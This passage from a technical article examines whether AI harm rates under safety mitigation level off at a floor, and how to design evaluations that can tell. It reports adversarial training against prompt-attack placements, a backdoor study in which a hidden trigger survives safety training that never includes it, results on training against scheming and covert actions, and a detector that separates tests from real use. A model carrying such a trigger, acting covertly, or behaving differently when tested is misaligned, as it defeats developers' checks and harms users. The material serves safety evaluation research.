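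A plateau can also include ordinary mistakes, as the last column of the table shows. With reasoning, the most robust model was wrong on 27% of attacked images and 27.5% of clean ones, so the attack was no longer causing measurable harm. A plot of only the attacked images would still seem to show a floor near 27%. The 39% for o1 also counts every wrong label as a successful attack, so some of it may come from images the model would have misread anyway.

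### Adversarial training and the choice of attack

Howe and colleagues worked with classifiers, which sort text into two groups, such as spam and ordinary email. This avoids any dispute about whether an attack succeeded. In each round of training, they attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and clean data.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size tested. Someone who stopped after five rounds could have mistaken the rate at that point for the lowest that adversarial training could reach.

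In the main task of Canale's reanalysis, the attack's success rate fell below 10% in all 16 runs and was still below 10% at the next checkpoint. No run lost more than two points of accuracy on clean data. These results are good evidence against a floor above 10% for this attack, but they provide little evidence either way about a floor at 1%.

The exponent relating the compute needed for mitigation to model size was estimated at 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. This estimate may be too low because the training recipe changed with size. The smaller models trained for more rounds, against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably inflated the compute they needed. For the four smallest models, which shared a recipe, the estimate was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87.

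When Howe and colleagues instead trained the classifiers on a weaker attack and tested them on the strong one, no model reached the 10% target. The lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%. Canale treats the compute needed to reach 10% in these runs as unknown rather than infinite. This is right because the rate might still have been falling when training stopped.

Protection also depended on the attack used in testing. Howe and colleagues trained models on attacks that add text to the end of the input. The protection carried over to a different, weaker method of choosing that text, with no sign of a plateau. When they moved the added text slightly before the end, large models kept most of their protection, but that of some smaller models levelled off. When they put the text at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

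A harm rate averaged over several attacks would combine these curves. If a tenth of attacks put the text at the beginning, and half of those always succeed, the average can't fall below 5%, however well training works against the rest. More training of the same kind wouldn't lower that floor, but adding the missing attack to the training data might.

### A backdoor that safety training doesn't reach

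Canale also ran a small study in which he built a persistent failure into five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. He trained them to give a fixed hostile reply whenever the prompt contained a trigger, then gave them up to 4,096 examples of safe behaviour and measured how often the trigger still worked.

When half of the safety examples contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to bring the rate below 10% at every model size. When none contained it, the backdoor remained after all 4,096 examples in four of the five models, and in the two largest it still worked on most prompts with the trigger.

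Both cases used the same kind of compute, and the run that failed used at least 16 times as much of it. They differed in whether the training data included the queries that caused the harm. Triggered queries are the persistent fraction from the survival models, because mitigation leaves them unchanged. A developer who doesn't know the trigger won't include it in the test either, so the measured rate could be zero while the rate on triggered queries stays high.

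Canale stored the backdoor in a small set of added weights and froze them, so safety training could counteract it but not edit it. He describes the persistence as a property of this setup, and the experiment doesn't show that real backdoors are this persistent. The experiment also used at most 4,096 examples, and some of the blind runs might have succeeded with more.

The same study shows that a single training run can mislead. Canale trained models to stop agreeing with whatever view a user expressed, aiming for agreement on at most 55% of questions, where 50% is the reference level. The only planned run of the 72-billion-parameter model hovered around the target and met it only at the largest budget, which made the largest model seem much harder to correct. Two runs added later both met the target after 128 to 256 examples. Testing the first run on more questions wouldn't have revealed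 this, because the oddity came from the training rather than the measurement.

Sometimes the obstacle was a side effect. The smallest model had to give fewer false answers, or state fewer risky preferences, without losing more than two points on a general knowledge test, and it did so in only one of six runs. A developer who ignored side effects could reduce almost any harm rate to zero by training a model to refuse everything, so a floor is often the lowest rate a mitigation can reach with acceptable side effects.

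### Why a before-and-after pair can't reveal a limit

Many of the most striking safety results compare a model before and after training. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that training against scheming reduced the rate of covert actions, such as hiding information from users, from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3. This comparison doesn't show whether more of the same training would bring the rate to 0.04% or leave it at 0.4%.

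If, for illustration, the two figures came from budgets of C = 1 and C = 100, a power law plus a constant could fit both exactly with any floor from zero to just under 0.4%.

| Assumed floor | Exponent needed | Rate at C = 1 | Rate at C = 100 | Rate at C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 13% | 0.4% | 0.012% |
| 0.2% | 0.90 | 13% | 0.4% | 0.203% |
| 0.39% | 1.55 | 13% | 0.4% | 0.390% |

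A larger test would measure the 13% and 0.4% rates more precisely, but it wouldn't help the developer choose between the rows. If more training never raises the rate, the floor can be at most about 0.4%, apart from sampling error. To choose between the rows, the developer needs results at more budgets, including at least one large enough for the rows to differ.

The same problem affects a much larger project, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents invent training methods for ten kinds of failure, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Every method got the same budget of about 30 minutes on one GPU. They scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw.

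Chen and colleagues plot rising curves, but the horizontal axis shows the number of methods tried so far. Each curve tracks the best score so far, which can't fall, and they point out that taking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores biases it upward. If a curve flattens, the agents may have run out of good ideas, or the methods may need more than 30 minutes of training. Looking for a floor would require training with one winning method for an hour, ten hours and a hundred hours.

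### A floor under one kind of mitigation

Friedrich and colleagues provide the clearest measured example of a rate that stays high when a mitigation, in this case filtering training data, is applied as fully as possible. They trained the same text-to-image model on about eight million images, changing only the share that a classifier had flagged as unsafe. Each trained model then generated 10,000 images, enough to detect rates far lower than the study found.

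| Unsafe training images | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|
| 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 1.2% (the original data) | 20.6% |
| 0% | 16.6% |

Filtering ends once all the flagged images are gone, whereas compute can always be increased, so Friedrich and colleagues could measure the rate at the limit of filtering directly. The curve they fitted includes a constant of 16.6%, but it has four parameters and is based on seven models, so the direct measurement is much more convincing.

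The 16.6% rate of unsafe outputs reported as irreducible is a floor only for filtering the training images. The image model relies on a separate text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers and was trained on its own unfiltered data. With the training images still filtered, replacing this encoder with another standard one lowered the rate to 14.7%, and replacing it with one trained to forget unsafe concepts lowered it to 9.6%. Tripling the size of the image model left the rate at 16.3%. A developer who had tried only filtering might reasonably have concluded that a sixth of these outputs would always be unsafe.

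The encoder's share of the floor is less clear. "No unsafe images" means that one classifier flagged none, and three other classifiers agreed with it on only 62% to 70% of a sample of training images. So some of the remaining failures may come from unsafe images that the first classifier missed.

Variation between training runs is also large. Friedrich and colleagues trained the filtered model with five random seeds and generated images with five more, and the rate ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%. The first row and first column of their results table are identical, so some entries may be copying errors. They tested each alternative encoder with only one training run. The 9.6% rate is below the range, so the safer encoder probably did help, but 14.7% is well inside it.

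The floor also depends on the prompts. Nine-tenths of them were adversarial, and the filtered model produced unsafe images for 18.3% of those and 1.2% of the ordinary ones. Friedrich and colleagues regard the 1.2% as classifier noise.

Further training the filtered model on about 3,100 attractive images raised the share of unsafe outputs from 16.6% to 25.3%, although none of the paper's classifiers had flagged any of those images as unsafe. The paper suggests that the extra training made the model better at producing realistic images in general, including unsafe ones.

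## Designing an evaluation that can separate a floor from a slow decline

Most published experiments on mitigation compute couldn't have separated a small floor from a slow decline, because they used too few outputs or compute budgets that were too close together. Before running an experiment, a developer can check whether it has this problem by choosing two curves that would lead to different decisions and calculating how much data it would take to tell them apart.

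### How many outputs the worked pair requires

The pair from the opening section is a power law, 0.1·C^−0.5, and a curve with a floor, 0.002 + 0.098·C^−0.544. Suppose first that the developer knows both formulas exactly and only has to decide which one is true. If the two predicted rates differ by d, the difference equals two standard errors when the number of independent outputs is

n = 4p(1 − p)/d².

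| Mitigation compute C | Power law | With a floor | Difference in percentage points | Outputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.16% | 3.00% | 0.16 | 44,000 to 47,000 |
| 100 | 1.00% | 1.00% | Almost none | Billions |
| 1,000 | 0.32% | 0.43% | 0.11 | 10,000 to 13,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.10% | 0.27% | 0.17 | 1,500 to 3,900 |

Each range comes from using one curve or the other for p. The differences at C = 10 and C = 10,000 are almost the same size, but the rate is much lower at the larger budget, so its standard error is smaller.

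A difference of two standard errors is not enough, because a test with that threshold would miss it about half the time. For a 5% false alarm rate and 90% power (the chance of detecting a real difference), the developer needs about 98,000 outputs at C = 10, but only 6,000 at C = 10,000. With those 6,000 outputs, a rule that rejects the power law when at least 11 are harmful would reject it 4% of the time if the power law is true and 92% of the time if the curve with the floor is true.

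In practice the developer also has to fit the curves, which takes more data. With three budgets equally spaced on a log scale, the test for a constant is whether the middle point lies clearly below the straight line joining the other two on a log-log plot. If the curve with the floor is the true one, reaching 90% power takes about 183,000 labelled outputs at each of the budgets 1, 10 and 100, or 550,000 in total. Widening the range to budgets of 1, 100 and 10,000 reduces this by a factor of 26, to about 7,000 at each budget, or 21,000 in total.

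Lourie and colleagues followed the same principle when they compared transformer designs at only three well-separated model sizes, using two to fit the curves and one to check them. They also calculated how an error at one size affects a forecast made by fitting a straight line to results at four sizes, equally spaced on a log scale, and extending it one more step. An error at the largest size shifts the forecast by the full amount of the error, while an error at the second-smallest size doesn't shift it at all.

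A wide range also helps with variation between training runs, which sampling more outputs from a single run can't reduce. Suppose the harm rate varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 20% of its value. At C = 10, the standard deviation is about 0.6 percentage points, nearly four times the difference between the curves. The developer would need about 60 runs to reduce the error to half that difference. At C = 10,000, the standard deviation is at most 0.05 points, so even a single run would usually be enough to tell which curve is correct.

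### When larger budgets are a bad bargain

The wider design uses 529,000 fewer outputs but 9,990 more units of mitigation compute, so it is cheaper only if a unit of compute costs less than about 53 labelled outputs. Training several times at each budget lowers that threshold. When safety training is expensive and an automated judge is cheap, the developer may only be able to afford extra outputs at small budgets, and may have to accept that they can't detect a small floor.

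More compute also adds little once the curve with the floor has nearly levelled off. If the floor is real, seeing the difference at two standard errors would take about 3,900 outputs at C = 10,000 and still take about 2,100 at C = 1,000,000.

More seriously, a large budget can change what the developer is measuring. A model trained a hundred times longer on safety data may start refusing ordinary requests, or may need a different learning rate or a new source of training examples. The point at the largest budget then comes from a different mitigation than the other points, and that change could create a bend in the curve or hide one. The developer should set limits on side effects in advance and exclude from the curve any run that exceeds them. If no run at a large budget stays within the limits, the usable range ends below that budget.

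### A procedure

1. Fix the queries, the sampling method and the judge before training. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a good source of queries. They take conversations from an earlier model's actual use, cut them off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Reusing the same conversations at every budget matters, because within a single model's deployment they often found more variation in misbehaviour over time than between one model and the next. Realistic conversations also make a test harder to recognise. A detector classified at least 98.9% of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations, and the rate for simulated ones was much closer to the real rate. The judge needs its own checks at each budget.

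2. Space the budgets evenly on a log scale, over as wide a range as the mitigation allows. Three is the minimum for detecting a bend, and four or five also show whether an estimated constant keeps falling as the budgets grow. The later budgets needn't be fixed at the start. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, begin with cheap runs, find several curves that fit them, and choose the next run by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the large-scale prediction, relative to its cost. On 65 scaling-law problems, this often came close to the accuracy of using all the data for about 10% of the training cost. Their method takes the formula as given, so a developer looking for a floor would need to include rival formulas among the candidate curves.

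3. Put most of the outputs where harm is rare. In the wider design, moving from 7,000 outputs per budget to about 1,100, 7,600 and 7,400 gives the same power with 16,000 in total instead of 21,000. Each output should answer a new query.

4. Train several runs with different random seeds at each budget, and tune each budget equally well. Lourie and colleagues found no recognisable scaling law in small models when they tried only 4 training configurations per size, and needed 256 for an accurate one. Those results concern training loss, but the danger is the same here. If a developer tunes the cheap runs thoroughly and can afford only one attempt at the largest budget, poor tuning alone could flatten the curve. The outputs used for tuning must be separate from those used to measure the harm rate.

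5. Register the candidate curves, the fitting method and the decision rule before seeing the results. The candidates should include at least a power law, a power law plus a constant, and a slow decline without a floor. For each one, the developer should record the range of predictions from all the fits that are about as good as the best, since Mlodozeniec and Frei showed how far apart such predictions can be.

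6. Hold out the largest budget, and collect enough outputs there to separate the registered predictions. In the earlier simulated example, the fitted curve with a constant predicted 0.37% at C = 10,000 and the logarithmic decline predicted 0.24%. Telling those apart at two standard errors takes roughly 6,000 to 9,000 outputs, not the 2,000 used there. Once the comparison is complete, the developer can refit all the curves with the largest budget included.

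7. Follow individual queries as well as the average. About 300 randomly chosen queries, each sampled repeatedly at every budget, will usually include some from a persistent 1%. If the same few queries account for the remaining harm at every budget, the developer can read them and look for what the mitigation is missing. Concentrating the sampling on the most uncertain queries may not save much. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports that this kind of adaptive allocation cut the number of outputs by more than 40% on some benchmarks, but offered little advantage on a jailbreak test where nearly all prompts got the same refusal behaviour.

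Williams and colleagues also illustrate why registration is useful. They registered forecasts of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, then revised them after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found two errors in the comparison figures, and correcting these raised the p-value for their method beating forecasts based on difficult prompts from 0.006 to 0.047. Their method did not beat the simple forecast that every rate would stay the same. Because the original plan was public, readers can see what changed and whom the changes favoured.

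### Looking at the results before the test ends

Developers often check results as labels arrive and stop when the answer looks clear. This invalidates an ordinary 5% test, because someone who recalculates the p-value after every output and stops when it falls below 0.05 will reject a true hypothesis if they continue for long enough. Anytime-valid tests keep the error rate at 5% no matter how often the developer looks or why they stop.

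*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) builds such tests as a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against a hypothesis before seeing each result. If the hypothesis is true, no betting strategy can be expected to make money. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. An auditor who rejects the hypothesis when the money reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of rejecting it if it is true.

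The simplest bet is a likelihood ratio. Suppose a developer wants to reject the hypothesis that the harm rate is at least 0.15%, and bets that it is actually 0.1%. Each output multiplies the money by its probability under the bet divided by its probability under the hypothesis:

- a harmful output multiplies it by 0.001/0.0015, or 0.667;
- a harmless output multiplies it by 0.999/0.9985, or 1.0005.

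If the true rate is 0.15%, the average multiplier is 0.0015 × 0.667 + 0.9985 × 1.0005, which is exactly 1 before rounding. If the true rate is higher, the average is below 1.

After 10,000 outputs, 8 of them harmful, the developer has 1.0005^9,992 × 0.667^8, or about 5.8 units of money. If the next output is harmful, this falls to 3.9, and if it is harmless, it rises very slightly. The developer can't reject the hypothesis yet but can continue. After 20,000 outputs, 17 of them harmful, the developer has 22.4 units and can stop and conclude that the rate is below 0.15%.

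This freedom makes the hypothesis harder to reject. A developer who had committed in advance to 10,000 outputs could have rejected it with 8 harmful ones, since a rate of 0.15% would produce 8 or fewer only 3.7% of the time.

The result also depends on the choice of bet. If the developer had bet on a rate of 0.05%, the same 20,000 outputs would have left only 3.8 units, because each harmful output would have cost the developer two-thirds of its remaining money. Zhou and colleagues therefore also let the auditor update the bet using earlier results, which is valid as long as the auditor sets each bet before seeing the next result. In their simulations, these adaptive bets generally had more power than fixed ones.

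A confidence sequence extends the idea to every possible rate. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, run a separate betting game against each candidate value and exclude the value once the money in its game reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 20 times the starting money, there is at least a 95% probability that the remaining values include the true rate throughout the test. The developer can plot this range as the labels arrive and stop the test when it is narrow enough.

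Some confidence sequences are much too wide for rare harms. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one based on Hoeffding's inequality and stops when the whole range is above or below a tolerated rate. The range's width doesn't depend on how rare the harm is, so even if every output were harmless, it would take about 1.5 million outputs to show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.15%. The bet described above would take about 6,000, and a test with a fixed sample size, using the rule of three, would take 2,000.

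Anytime-valid tests let the developer decide when to stop, but the choice of queries still matters. Zhou and colleagues let the auditor seek out the cases most likely to fail, in order to find any sizeable group of inputs on which a system does badly. This can take as few as 20 observations when failures are common, but they point out that such a sample can't be used to draw conclusions about average performance, so it doesn't estimate p(C). To bound the harm rate, the developer must keep drawing queries at random from the stated distribution, or correct for any other way of choosing them. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) studies the second approach, using predictions from past data to choose questions while keeping the guarantee valid even if the predictions are poor.

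Passing an audit is also weak evidence if the auditor isn't good at finding failures. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, systems with a failure mode often passed audits that used a fixed sampling plan.

### Replacing zero with a tolerance

No amount of testing can establish that a floor is exactly zero, but a developer can often find out whether it is below some tolerance ε. The tolerance should come from how much harm is acceptable at the scale of actual use. Let V be the number of queries a day, a the share of them that belong to the tested kind, g the share of harmful outputs that other safeguards stop, and H the number of harmful outputs a day that the developer will accept reaching users. Then

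ε = H/[V·a·(1 − g)].

Suppose a service gets a billion queries a day, one in 1,000 of them asks about a hazardous subject, a filter stops 90% of the harmful answers, and the developer will accept at most 150 of them a day reaching users. The tolerance for harmful answers to those hazardous queries, before filtering, is then 150/100,000, or 0.15%.

Each of these inputs can be wrong. The filter's 90% is the riskiest, because the harmful outputs that survive mitigation may also be the hardest for a filter to recognise, so the developer should measure g on outputs from the mitigated model. Harmful answers to all other queries need a separate allowance. Different harms also need different tolerances, and Canale sets a separate tolerated rate for each category of risk.

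For some harms, the formula gives a tolerance too low for any sampling test to verify. If a developer would accept one catastrophic output a year from a model that answers a billion queries a day, with no other safeguard, ε is about 3 × 10^−12. Under the rule of three, verifying a rate that low would take about a trillion clean outputs. The developer then needs stronger safeguards outside the model, which raise the tolerance for the model.

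Unanticipated kinds of harm are harder still, because there is no judge for them yet. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real responses for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed their audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, they could rule out only kinds more common than about 0.003%, roughly seven times the bound the rule of three gives for a single known harm. A new kind just below that threshold would appear almost 29,000 times in a billion responses, which could be a single day's output. They also note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

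### Below, above or undecided

Suppose the tolerance is 0.15% and the developer has tested budgets of 1, 100 and 10,000, using the same number of independent outputs, fixed in advance, at each. The rate was 10% at a budget of 1 and 1% at a budget of 100. The table shows what different results at the largest budget would support. The bounds are one-sided, at 95% confidence.

| Harmful outputs at C = 10,000 | Bounds on the rate there | Conclusion about the floor |
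|---|---|---|
| 17 in 20,000 | At most 0.13% | Below ε, if more compute never raises the rate |
| 30 in 20,000 | At least 0.11%, at most 0.20% | Undecided |
| 53 in 20,000 | At least 0.21% | Undecided, although the rate at this budget is above ε |
| 265 in 100,000 | At least 0.24% | Above ε, if the curve is a power law plus a constant |

The developer can reach the first conclusion without a formula for the curve, and it answers the practical question because the developer already has a model that meets the tolerance. If the queries come from a simulated deployment, the developer should leave a margin. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates in actual use, but one was too low by a factor of 21, mostly because the simulation didn't reproduce the real environment closely enough. To allow for a factor of five, the upper bound would have to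 be below 0.03%.

The third and fourth rows have the same observed rate, 0.265%, and fitting a power law plus a constant gives an estimated floor of 0.20% in both. With 20,000 outputs per budget, the lower 95% limit for the floor is about 0.125%, which is below the tolerance ε of 0.15%. With 100,000, the limit is about 0.17%, so the developer can report a floor above ε under that formula. If a registered slow decline fits equally well and eventually falls below ε, the report should include it too, and the overall conclusion is "undecided".

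A developer who only needs to plan for compute budgets it can obtain can use a weaker assumption. In the third row, the rate at C = 10,000 is at least 0.21%. If it falls no faster than C^−0.5 from there, it stays above the tolerance until the budget has nearly doubled. If it falls no faster than C^−0.13, which is the slope at that point of the curve with the floor, it stays above the tolerance until the budget has grown about twelvefold. Under the second assumption, a developer who can't obtain twelve times as much compute could stop relying on this mitigation alone, whether or not the rate would eventually reach zero.
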